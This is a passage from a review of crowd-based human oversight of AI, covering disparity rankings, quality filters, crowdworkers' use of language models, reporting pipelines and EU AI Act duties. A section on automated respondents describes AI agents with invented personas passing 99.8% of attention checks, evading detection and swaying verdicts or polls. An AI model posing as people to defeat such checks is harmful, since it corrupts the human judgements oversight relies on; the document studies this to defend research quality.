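| Reading at bedtime | 85% of very conservative characters read an extra page, compared with 40% of liberal ones | 45 | 306 |

Three of these cases have the same gap between groups but very different ranks. Across all the cases, a larger gap went with higher priority only for cases about politics. The area of life explained just 6.4% of the variation in priority.

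Participants gave higher priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases in which every character from some group had made the same choice. Such unanimity added 0.36 to a case's score. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase would make the case win 59% of comparisons with an otherwise similar one.

Gender-identity cases received the lowest priority overall. One possible reason, based on the written explanations, is that participants often considered whether a pattern seemed realistic and tended to set it aside if it did. One found it believable that non-binary people would make their own name tags. Another thought something was wrong with a case in which male characters called carers more often than female ones did, because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

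A crowd that accepts familiar stereotypes will be a poor judge of which ones to investigate. This study gives only limited evidence of how common the problem is, since 13 of the 451 usable explanations, from eight people, used a stereotype to endorse a disparity. Some participants who found the non-binary characters' choices believable were thinking about discrimination, which differs from prejudice. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge they can't say why the gender-identity cases ranked low.

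The ranking also hides objections that participants raised in their explanations. One participant complained that the fishing tournament case made Native Americans seem less outgoing than Hispanic or Latino people, but the case ranked 278th. Participants gave opposing interpretations of 31 cases. Alexander and colleagues fitted one ranking to all participants' choices, so it can't show whether non-binary participants would have ranked the gender-identity cases higher.

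The researchers describe several other limits. They searched for disparities and did not adjust their significance tests for repeated attempts, so the atlas doesn't show how common such disparities are. The agents played assigned characters in hypothetical situations with two options, whereas a real assistant might infer its user's background and act over many steps. The scenarios cover common American activities and only three characteristics.

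Participants were not a representative sample of the public or of the affected communities. The researchers told them that every disparity was statistically significant and also added illustrations, either of which could have influenced them. The explanations cover only 102 of the 306 cases, and people may have thought of their reasons after choosing. A forced choice shows which case people would review first, but not whether either case is harmful. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend using the ranking to guide further investigation and keeping dissenting interpretations alongside it.

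### Recognising a harm and giving it priority

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue that a good auditor should reason about a system's values as well as detect its errors. They asked 110 people recruited through Prolific to judge descriptions of public-sector AI systems, such as tools for allocating housing or detecting immigration fraud. Each person judged up to three of the 13 systems. Participants rated the risk of a mistake, identified groups that the system might harm and said which group developers should focus on most.

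Risk ratings varied with the system, from an average of 4.34 out of 5 for detecting immigration fraud to 3.13 for managing renewable energy. Some people also gave higher ratings than others across all the systems they saw, and differences between individuals accounted for about 37% of the variance. Jackson and colleagues call this combination "principled subjectivity", meaning that people apply stable values while adapting to the circumstances.

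The study shows that participants adapted to the circumstances, but its evidence for stable values is weaker, because someone could consistently give high ratings out of general caution. None of the five personal values in the model significantly predicted the ratings, and only one of the six beliefs about fairness did.

Participants' stated principles could also conflict. About 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs or well-being, so at least 39% must have agreed with both. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may have been unsure what a "main goal" was. They also acknowledge that their worked example, about a social worker concerned with housing and employment, may have steered participants towards questions of social equity.

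The study's most relevant finding for combining judgements is a gap between recognising a possible harm and prioritising it. Participants identified veterans and parents relatively more often as groups at risk than as groups developers should focus on. The reverse was true for people of low socioeconomic status. If this gap is real, organisers who collect only priorities will miss some harms that the same overseers recognised.

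The evidence for the gap is thin. Jackson and colleagues report standardised residuals, which measure how far each count departs from the count expected if there were no gap. All the reported residuals are below 2, the usual threshold for a notable departure, and the paper gives no overall test result.

The wording of the questions could also produce a gap. Someone who thinks a housing tool might harm poor tenants, disabled tenants and parents can name all three groups when asked who is at risk. When asked which group is most important to focus on, she has to leave some out, even though she may be willing to act on all three harms.

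### Deliberation

Jackson and colleagues conclude that public oversight should focus on helping people deliberate about how shared principles apply to a particular system, rather than on demographic representation, partly because they found no significant demographic differences in risk ratings. But their participants worked alone, so the study didn't test deliberation. Their sample may also have been too small to detect modest differences between groups. And people who agree about the risk of a mistake may still disagree about whether an output is demeaning.

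Unlike a voting formula, discussion can give people information or arguments they didn't have. In van Berkel and colleagues' experiment on predicting reoffending, one worker's knowledge of how states classify drink-driving changed the group's decision. Users of WeAudit could similarly learn from one another by discussing reports. But people may also give in to pressure, and the group's final verdict doesn't show whether this happened. Organisers can get some idea of how much opinions shifted by recording private votes before and after the discussion, and any remaining objections.

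How organisers form the groups also matters. If they divide the 100 overseers in the invented case into 20 groups of five, at least eight will include no one from the group portrayed. In many of the others, a single member may have to persuade four people who see no problem. Organisers could let the 12 members of the portrayed group meet first and then present their views to the others. Jackson and colleagues cite STELA, a method in which Bergman and colleagues held deliberative sessions with under-represented groups. A separate meeting gives members more chance to develop their arguments, although it may also encourage them to agree with one another.

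### Should affected people's judgements count for more?

Fleisig and colleagues argue for paying particular attention to the people a statement targets, because they are the ones it would harm and they probably have the most relevant experience of that harm. The moderators in the jury experiment gave similar reasons. Seven of the 16 mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, and six mentioned marginalisation or historical harm.

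Organisers might give affected people's judgements extra weight because these people know more about the harm or because they bear it, and the two reasons lead to different rules. If the reason is knowledge, organisers should give extra weight to anyone who has it, including outsiders, but only on questions where it improves judgements. Evidence that groups give different ratings is not enough to show such an improvement. If the reason is bearing the harm, affected people have a claim to extra influence even when others understand the harm equally well.

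One objection to giving affected people's judgements more weight is that a public system affects everyone to some degree, so each person should have an equal say. Another is that affected people may favour their own interests, as workers did when they rated an algorithm as fairer after it decided in their favour. Members of a group can also accept stereotypes about themselves. In the atlas study, one participant wrote "us Conservatives are patient", and explained liberal characters' behaviour by calling them lazy.

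Giving a group's judgements extra weight also doesn't settle disagreements within the group. Fleisig and colleagues warn against assuming that a group has one opinion, and note that some statements set groups against each other. If a post accuses members of one minority of attacking another, both groups are affected and may want opposite decisions.

These are good arguments against giving any group an automatic veto, but they don't justify ignoring an objection from 75% of the people portrayed. Organisers can let a group's objections trigger a review without letting them determine its outcome. Fleisig and colleagues propose that software do something similar by referring a comment to a human moderator when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's.

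With real overseers, the rule could be to review any case that at least half of the members of the group portrayed have flagged. If each of the 12 members had a 20% chance of objecting, the same as anyone else, they would trigger an unnecessary review only about 2% of the time. With three members, two flags would be enough, and that rate would rise to 10%. Organisers therefore need more members of a very small group in the crowd before they can rely on the rule.

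### Who decides which group is affected?

Any rule that gives affected people a special role requires someone to identify them, and researchers can get this wrong. Jackson and colleagues compared participants' answers with their own list of groups each system was likely to affect. On average, participants named 51.6% of the listed groups. When participants named groups that were on no system's list, such as veterans or people of particular sexual orientations, the researchers classed the answers as "false positives".

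One of the systems evaluated teaching materials. The researchers gave it the lowest severity score, 1 out of 5, and listed parental status as the only affected characteristic. Only 29.6% of responses included that characteristic, and participants gave the system an average risk rating of 4.00, higher than the 3.86 they gave to a system that allocated housing. By the researchers' standard, someone who worried about how textbooks portray ethnic minorities had given a wrong answer, but the mismatch could just as easily mean that the researchers had missed something.

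Software also makes mistakes when identifying the groups that a comment targets. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to do this and compared its answers with their own for 100 comments. It named exactly the same groups for 58% of them and got at least a partial match for 81%. A third of the groups it missed were racial. An organiser who relied on this model would sometimes consult the wrong people, which is one reason to use it only to suggest cases for closer examination.

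Organisers can also ask overseers which groups they belong to, but this requires people to reveal private information, which may be unsafe for members of persecuted groups. Fleisig and colleagues found that three facts about raters predicted their ratings about as well as a full set of demographic details: their race, whether they thought toxic posts were a problem and which kinds of online media they used. Asking for less reduces the risk to privacy, but an answer about media use can't establish that someone belongs to the group portrayed.

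A better starting point would be to ask a varied set of people, in an open question, whom the system could harm. The organisers could publish the list, invite others to challenge it, and recruit from the groups on it before anyone votes. They would still have to decide which suggestions to accept, but people they had left out could object before the results were known.

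## Can paid crowds be relied on, and could language models replace them?

Votes, weights and rankings are of little use unless a real person looked at each case and answered honestly. Paid workers have a reason to hurry, and they can now ask a language model to do the task for them. Organisers therefore filter the answers, but when the question is subjective, a filter can easily remove the people whose views the organisers most wanted.

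### Checking answers that have no key

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how researchers report labellers' work, lists the usual quality controls as including attention checks, questions with known answers and repeated questions. Many organisers also calculate how often each worker agrees with the others.

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer. For example, workers might have to choose "completely disagree" or say whether they were born on 30 February. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, so these checks suit subjective tasks fairly well, but some groups fail them more often than others. *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024) describes a 2018 German survey with an instruction hidden in the text before a question about a referendum. Respondents were supposed to ignore the question and click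 on a logo. Attention varied with age, gender and education, so removing everyone who failed would probably have biased the sample. Rettig and Blom recommend shorter texts instead, and warn against relying on response times alone, because a fixed cutoff treats fast readers as inattentive.

Questions with known answers are less useful for a subjective task, because the organisers have to write the answer key themselves and a worker can fail by disagreeing with them. The organisers can limit the questions to extreme cases, but a correct answer then shows only that the worker recognises an extreme case. Even a question that seems to have one right answer may be arguable. In van Berkel and colleagues' experiment on predicting reoffending, for example, the graphs gave workers a reason to accept the two fake predictors.

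Organisers can also show a worker the same case twice and compare her answers, which requires no answer key. But she may have good reason to change her mind after seeing 40 other captions, and a worker who clicks "fine" every time would pass the check.

Agreement scores cause the most problems. Suppose 100 workers judge 20 captions, of which two are plainly insulting and four others demean a particular group in ways only its members notice.

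| Workers | Number | Captions flagged | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, outside the group portrayed | 80 | 2 | 100% |
| Attentive, in the group portrayed | 10 | 6 | 80% |
| Careless, clicking "fine" every time | 10 | 0 | 90% |

Dropping the ten lowest scorers removes every member of the group portrayed and keeps every careless worker, so the share of workers who object to the four captions falls from 10% to zero. Using the two insulting captions as questions with known answers would have caught all ten careless workers and nobody else.

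Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found much the same problem in real crowds. They tested three ways of scoring workers' reliability on the DICES chatbot ratings and on a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. The people who collected the data had already marked 15% and 19% of participants as "spammers", so an organiser who removed nobody would have classified 85% and 81% correctly. None of the methods did better than that on the Mechanical Turk survey. Two did slightly better on DICES, and they worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people.

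Most of the supposed spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, whereas many filters are designed to catch erratic answers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of workers based on their labels. They relied on the original checks to determine who was a spammer, and those checks may have caught some sincere people.

A filter can do better if it accounts for workers' backgrounds. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that allows groups to have different answers and looks for workers who depart from their own group's pattern. In simulations, it recovered the answers of both the majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data. Accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the simulated spam rate rose from zero to 25%, and some items had too few minority workers for the model to tell dissent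 from spam. Organisers who use such a method also have to ask workers which groups they belong to.

### Answers written by a language model

The best-known estimates of crowdworkers' use of language models are now old. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West concluded that workers on Mechanical Turk widely used models to produce text. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated the rate at about 30% on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The answers written with a model were good but more alike.

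That loss of variety can make an oversight crowd's average much less precise. Suppose 30 of 100 overseers submit the same model's answer and the other 70 judge independently. If the model's errors are as large as a typical person's, the crowd's average is only as precise as that of about ten independent people, because one error counts 30 times. If hurdles reduce the 30 to 15, the average is as precise as that of about 32 independent people.

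Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers in 2025 and 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. This is a count of researchers who noticed the problem, so it doesn't measure what share of workers used a model. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported such answers more often (60%), which suggests that others had missed them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

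Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used a language model for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have done so for reasons other than using a model.

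These figures come from writing tasks. A worker who only has to click "fine" or "not fine" saves little time by consulting a model, though she may still do so if she is unsure. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that consulting a model can distort the judgement as well as its wording. An organiser who wants a chatbot reviewed may then mistake another chatbot's opinion for that of a varied crowd.

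### Automated respondents

An AI agent can also complete a whole task without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one with o4-mini, an OpenAI model. He gave it a different invented age, sex, race, education and income for each run, and tested it on 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

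Organisers who monitored the make-up of their crowd might not notice such agents, because the invented people could fill the quotas. A few agents could also change a close verdict. If 52 of 100 overseers flag a case, adding five agents that pass it reduces the share flagging it to 49.5%. A company under scrutiny, or one of its competitors, could have a motive to add them. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased agents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

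However, Westwood gave his agent the surveys directly. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this is much easier than running agents inside a managed panel, where each agent would need an established account and have to evade the platform's monitoring over many tasks. They also object that Westwood did not release his code, so other researchers can't check his claims. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between direct access and a managed panel is sound.

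Two attempts to measure how many agents are in online panels gave very different answers. One of them, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like those of old scripted bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents.

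Prolific funded this study and made the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a trial and none of the 124 that people completed. Four of the five agents were the commercial products ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, so the trial is weaker evidence about agents built to avoid detection. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

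*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that the share of participants who failed its AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven online platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The gap suggests a problem on the worst platforms, but some of the online failures could have come from careless humans, since people may concentrate harder when tested in person than at home.

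Other signs of automation have proved unreliable. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had reported possible bots in one of their Prolific datasets accepted that a critic had shown their evidence to be insufficient, but they still consider online behavioral studies vulnerable.

Analysing the answers more closely helps only a little. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that software could detect answers a model had written in full, but did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey in an assigned character. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75. This score is the chance that the software rates a random agent as more suspicious than a random person, so guessing would score 0.5. At 0.75, an organiser who rejected everyone the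 software flagged would reject many real people.

Video may be a better test for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of agents passed a video attention check. But Westwood designed his agent to process video, so this advantage may not last.

Platforms increasingly check the person and the device as well as the answers. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) describes live identity checks when people join Prolific. CloudResearch, another recruitment platform, matches a government identity document with a selfie and monitors mouse movements and typing. CloudResearch puts the AI agents it detects at less than 0.1%, which leaves out any it missed. Prolific says its bot check was right every time it flagged someone in testing, but a tool could achieve this by flagging only the obvious cases.

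Identity checks make it expensive to create hundreds of false accounts. They can't show who wrote a particular answer, since a verified worker can hand the task to an agent. They also exclude people who have no accepted identity document or don't want to show one. These include some migrants, whom organisers may particularly want to oversee a system that affects them.

### Simulated crowds

Organisers could instead use a language model openly, prompting it to answer as a member of each social group. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulated people could reduce costs and the difficulty of finding a representative sample. Real surveys also miss people who decline to take part. In the job-portrait example, a model could supply all 16,200 judgements for the 18 groups without recruitment, including groups for which the platforms can't find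 enough people. Using a model would also spare people from reading abusive material.

This is a saving only if the simulated people judge as real people would. In an early test, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT to adopt different personas and compared its answers with a survey of American public opinion. ChatGPT's answers varied less than real people's. It has changed a great deal since, so this doesn't show how a current model would perform.

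Westwood's agent shows that a newer model can still turn a tendency into a rule. Among its characters, 94.3% of those over 65 owned their homes, but none of those under 30 did. Characters without a high-school education knew 30% of state capitals, while those with postgraduate degrees knew 95.5%. Westwood wanted each character to seem plausible and did not try to match the population, so these figures aren't a fair test of the best simulation he could have built. But they show that a group can be unrealistic even when each member seems plausible. GPT-5.4 did something similar in the 2026 atlas study, where all 20 of its non-binary characters made their own name tags.

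Uniformity matters a great deal when organisers are looking for dissent. Suppose 30% of older applicants would object to the tag "frail". A model that always gives the most common answer when playing an older applicant will approve the tag in every simulated interview, so the organisers won't see the objection. They might never suspect this, because the wording of the answers could still vary, as it did in the written explanations from Westwood's agent.

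Safety training may also limit which people a model can imitate. On a scale that measures how much people want chaos, Westwood's agent never agreed with two of the statements. He thought safety training was a likely reason, and could correct the problem by editing the prompt. An organiser without human answers for comparison might not notice the problem.

For this reason, replacing people entirely is hard to justify. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour note that earlier tests of simulated opinions relied on costly surveys of real people and had mixed results. They propose cheaper quality checks to decide whether a simulation is good enough for early-stage deliberation. These checks can help organisers reject a bad simulation, but passing them does not show that members of a group would agree with the opinions a model generated for them. Jury learning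 has a firmer basis because it starts from ratings that particular people gave.

The case for models is much stronger when they search for faults, because organisers can check each finding. Velutharambath and colleagues used Qwen3.5, an open language model, in this way to analyse written answers to their own survey. Two researchers identified 26 themes. The model, working separately, added two that they accepted, but it also produced many near-duplicates that a person had to sort through. An organiser could likewise ask a model to suggest captions that might demean older applicants, then ask older applicants about them.

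### Pay, rejection and distress

Crowd judgements are cheap partly because the pay is low. Prolific respondents in *Generative Gap Filling* earned the equivalent of about $12 an hour. A practitioner quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) had trouble finding medical experts to label X-rays and scans at $75 or $100 an hour.

Workers bear much of the harm when a quality check is wrong. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Only five had used a detection tool, and the most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Even at the 2.4% false-positive rate from the in-person tests, an organiser would wrongly accuse 24 of every 1,000 honest workers. Organisers can limit the harm by excluding doubtful answers from the analysis but still paying for them.

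Some requesters, the people who post tasks on these platforms, also reject good work so that they can keep it without paying. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice and notes that Amazon was slow to respond when workers complained. It adds that US workplace safety rules don't cover these workers, who have no human resources department to complain to.

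Oversight can expose workers to hate speech, sexual violence or pictures of injuries. Recruiting the people a system affects can make this worse, because they may have to read abuse about their own group, as some participants did in the study by Weidinger and colleagues. Distress can also bias the findings, because if the most distressed workers leave early, those who remain will probably give milder ratings.

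*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that several teams have tried new pay structures, mental health resources and better communication between engineers and labellers. These experiments are encouraging, but they don't show that such measures are common or prevent harm. Organisers of an oversight exercise could at least describe the material honestly before people accept the task, and pay them in full for cases they choose to skip.

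### Asking overseers who they are

Organisers can't tell whether a crowd is diverse without collecting personal data about its members. A practitioner in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* said some of the relevant questions might be illegal to ask in some countries.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from processing data about a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is an exception, though EU or national law can rule it out in some situations. Another exception covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. The prohibition doesn't cover age, sex or nationality, but organisers still need a legal basis for collecting them and should collect no more than they need.

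The law therefore makes some of the most useful diversity factors the hardest to record. Political leaning predicted people's judgements about bail better than age or gender, but it falls into the protected category. Consent must also be freely given, and a worker who has to state her ethnicity to get a paid task may not have much choice. Organisers can reduce this problem by offering a "prefer not to say" option and paying workers who choose it the same amount.

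Workers can be identified from their answers even after their names are removed, for example if only one worker from a small country is gay and over sixty. The risk grows when a platform also holds workers' identity documents and recordings of how they type. Organisers can take the precautions that the FairFare and Shipt researchers took with pay records, and delete the answers after finishing the analysis.

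### Why data teams resist diversity

Kapania and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed AI practitioners about diversity among annotators, the people who label data. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, practitioners were increasingly aware that this diversity matters for fairness and for making datasets representative, but they rarely planned for it. They often couldn't see whom annotation companies hired, and they found it hard to decide how workers' differences should enter the task. Kapania and colleagues connected this resistance to a belief that labels should be neutral and objective, under which a worker's background is a source of error.

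The same belief makes agreement scores seem an obvious measure of quality. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) notes that requesters often select crowdworkers on quality metrics rather than knowledge or experience. A worker who repeatedly notices something others miss can then lose access to the tasks where her knowledge would be most useful.

Rothschild, Wang and colleagues argue that requesters should treat workers as experts on the data. They interviewed 52 requesters in 2022 and 2023 and found that many held untested assumptions about who the workers were and chose them using improvised qualification tasks. Workers see a dataset item by item, so they are well placed to notice that it barely includes some group. But requesters have tended to discourage workers from raising such concerns, and the platforms make it difficult for workers to reach anyone who can act on them.

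The interviews were with requesters, so they don't measure how much workers' advice would improve a dataset. The organisers of the job-portrait exercise could find out cheaply by adding a paid question at the end, asking workers what was wrong with the pictures, the tags or the other questions. A worker who had judged 30 pictures might report, for example, that none of them showed anyone over sixty.

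## When do a crowd's findings change a system?

Crowds usually can't make a company act on their findings. If a crowdworker points out that the test portraits include nobody over sixty, nothing changes until someone at the company reads her comment, believes it and has the authority to add portraits of older people. Companies sometimes act on what users find, as Twitter did when it removed its cropping algorithm eight months after the September 2020 audit.

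### From a report to a fix

Suppose an overseer reports that the job-portrait tagger described a 62-year-old applicant as "frail". Someone first has to read the report, check whether others have reported the same thing and decide how urgent it is. At five minutes each, 2,000 reports would take one person about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

An engineer then tries to reproduce the fault. She needs the portrait, the date and the version of the tagger, because the supplier may have updated it since. If the report gives only "it insulted an older man", she has nothing to test. An image generator's faults are harder to reproduce because its pictures vary from one attempt to the next. If a harmful picture appears in 2% of attempts, an engineer who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and may close the report as a mistake.

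One confirmed bad tag could be a fluke, so the team measures how often it occurs. It might run 500 portraits of people over sixty and 500 of people under forty through the system, and find "frail" on 40 of the older people (8%) and two of the younger ones (0.4%). These rates also give the team a baseline for judging a repair.

A manager then has to assign the problem to people who can solve it. The company in this example rents the tagger, so its engineers can filter out a tag but can't retrain the model. Some complaints aren't engineering problems, such as the objection that employers shouldn't run applicants' portraits through software at all.

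The team might filter out "frail" in an afternoon, but the tagger could keep tagging the same people as "weak". The team therefore has to retest, preferably with new portraits and with the overseers who objected. A small retest can miss a remaining problem. Suppose the supplier retrains the tagger, but "frail" still appears on 8% of older people's portraits. A retest on 25 portraits of older people would have a 12% chance of producing no "frail" tags. The team would need 36 portraits to bring that chance below 5%.

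Losses multiply across the steps from report to repair. If triage, reproduction, measurement, assignment, repair and retesting each let through 80% of valid reports, only 26% would end in a confirmed fix.

### Whom companies ask

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* draws on interviews with twelve practitioners, who described much of this process. All of them worked in the US, most at large technology companies. The researchers looked for people interested in involving users, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is.

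Eight of the twelve practitioners had used fairness toolkits, software that calculates how a model's results differ between groups. These tools gave them aggregate figures but couldn't show why an output offended someone, so most practitioners also talked to users, individually or in focus groups.

Such conversations are hard to scale up. One team's products covered so many languages that focus groups were no longer practical, so it posted a task on Mechanical Turk asking workers whether sentences were offensive. The workers flagged many offensive sentences that the team's models had missed. Nine of the twelve practitioners had used crowdsourcing or collected feedback inside the product. A crowdsourcing pipeline is a convenient starting point because teams can already use it to post tasks, pay people and count their answers.

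But companies built these pipelines for work in which it matters little who does the task. Six practitioners struggled to decide which groups to recruit for audits, where the choice matters a great deal. A team working on image search started combining identities and ended up with what one member called "a billion different categories".

Finding the right people was also difficult. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or previous users. One US company with few Asian employees had trouble recruiting people from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries, which has a disputed name. Recruiting through personal contacts works worst for the communities a team knows least about, and the team is also most likely to have missed something there.

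All twelve practitioners paid their user auditors. Payment is simple when the task is fixed, but one practitioner wondered whether to pay people who explore a system freely for their time, discussions or hypotheses. Another company gave good auditors stars and ranked them on a leaderboard, partly by how many other auditors endorsed their feedback. Counting endorsements could discourage people from reporting a fault that nobody else has noticed.

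More recent interviews suggest that companies kept using crowdsourcing when they turned to generative AI. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners who had already involved users in evaluating generative AI systems. All seven used crowdsourcing platforms to bring outsiders into audits or red-teaming. Five said a key reason was to draw on people's varied experience, but that their teams struggled to do so.

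The design of the task may be part of the problem. The researchers also watched 11 members of the public test an image generator. These users often found harmful pictures when they drew on their own lives, such as places they had lived or jobs they knew, but nearly all did so only after the researchers told them to. An organiser can therefore recruit a varied crowd and still get little benefit from its variety.

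Ten practitioners who later looked at the reports from the students' audit of Stable Diffusion found them insightful and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work. This suggests that companies could act on such reports, but it isn't evidence that any of them led to a fix.

### Where companies lose reports

Some findings never reach the company as reports. One practitioner in the earlier interviews recalled users who looked for the worst output they could produce and then posted it on social media. Half of the twelve worried about publicity. One of them thought a detailed audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

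Other reports lack enough detail or come from users who misunderstood the task. Explaining more to users can help. After one team told users why it had designed its recommender a certain way, the users began to ask whether they wanted recommendations made that way at all. But companies are reluctant to explain too much, and one practitioner feared that revealing details of a language model would help competitors.

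Reports that get past this stage still have to persuade managers, and all twelve practitioners said they needed clear numbers to do that. When developers asked one practitioner what percentage of users thought the recommendations were bad, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story". The product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

Users' stories can also persuade people when numbers don't. Five practitioners collected quotes from users as evidence for arguments with colleagues. One explained that a graph of a model's bias doesn't feel like a tangible risk to a business owner, but a customer's bad experience does. The report about the "frail" tag would probably be most persuasive if it included both the 8% figure and an account from an applicant who received the tag.

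Large-scale evidence is hardest to get for people a company has overlooked. A practitioner working on language technology wanted to test it with marginalised communities, but the company's data scientists would not approve the study without such evidence. None existed, because the company had never counted these people as users.

The source of a report can matter more than its content. Eight of the twelve practitioners said that companies favour some users' complaints over others'. One said that the business team would have to put concerns from a large group at a major research institute ahead of those from a single user at a community college. Another said that business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience.

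A few conversations with past donors from minority backgrounds led one team to change how it defined a problem and developed its models, without the need for a large crowd. The team was building a model to predict who would donate to a client, using a database "full of rich white people". The practitioner who described the case was a senior director at a company of 10 to 50 people, and the director's authority may have mattered as much as what the donors said.

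### Participation for show

A company can invite users to audit its product, publicise the invitation and then ignore what they find. One practitioner warned that teams risk "ethics-washing", or using ethical activity to improve their image, if they don't act on reports from their most marginalised users. Private reporting can weaken users' position because it lets the company decide whether to act without the pressure of a public complaint.

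Another objection is that users may do work that a company would otherwise pay professionals to do, and that the company may use their findings in ways they would have opposed. For example, someone who reports that a face-recognition system fails on people like her may not want the police to have a version that works.

Payment partly answers the objection. It compensates people in organised studies but not users who report faults while using a product, and it gives neither group a say in what happens to their findings.

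The interview study suggests borrowing a practice from security bug bounties: the person who finds a fault tells the company privately and may publish it if the company hasn't fixed it by a deadline. This gives engineers time to work and users back some of their power. It would be harder to apply to a demeaning caption than to a security hole, because the user and the company may disagree about what counts as a fix. The study also suggests Turkopticon and WeAreDynamo, platforms that supported collective action by crowdworkers, as models for helping user auditors press a company together.

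Defenders of participation can also reply that reports help employees who want to improve a product. Three of the twelve practitioners had no official responsibility for fairness and used evidence from users to win over their colleagues. If users refused to take part, these employees would have less evidence to persuade their colleagues, and the company could release the product anyway.

These replies justify taking part in some audits, but they don't defend a company that publishes only the number of participants. A more convincing record would show how many reports the company received, confirmed and rejected, why it rejected them, and how many of the reported problems it fixed.

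### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places its main duties of human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment, so the system in the job-portrait example would probably count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

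The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Crowdworkers who judge 30 portraits each and can't stop the system don't meet this description. A company could use a crowd in addition to its designated overseers, but neither article requires it to.

A crowd's findings could still have legal consequences. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. The article doesn't limit where that reason can come from, so a well-documented report from a crowd could supply it. Companies worried about triggering these duties therefore have a motive not to ask for such reports.

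Members of the public can also act without the company's invitation. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the authority that enforces it. Workers have a weaker role under Article 26, which requires an employer to tell them and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work but doesn't give them a vote on it.

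The Act requires more than one overseer in one situation. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But some false matches are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of them are lookalikes, which each person confirms 38% of the time, and each person confirms 2% of the rest. The individual rate is still 20%, but both people will confirm 7.2%. A second check also blocks more true matches. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of them,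 and these mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree blocks 19%.

The oversight duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for systems listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Those for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

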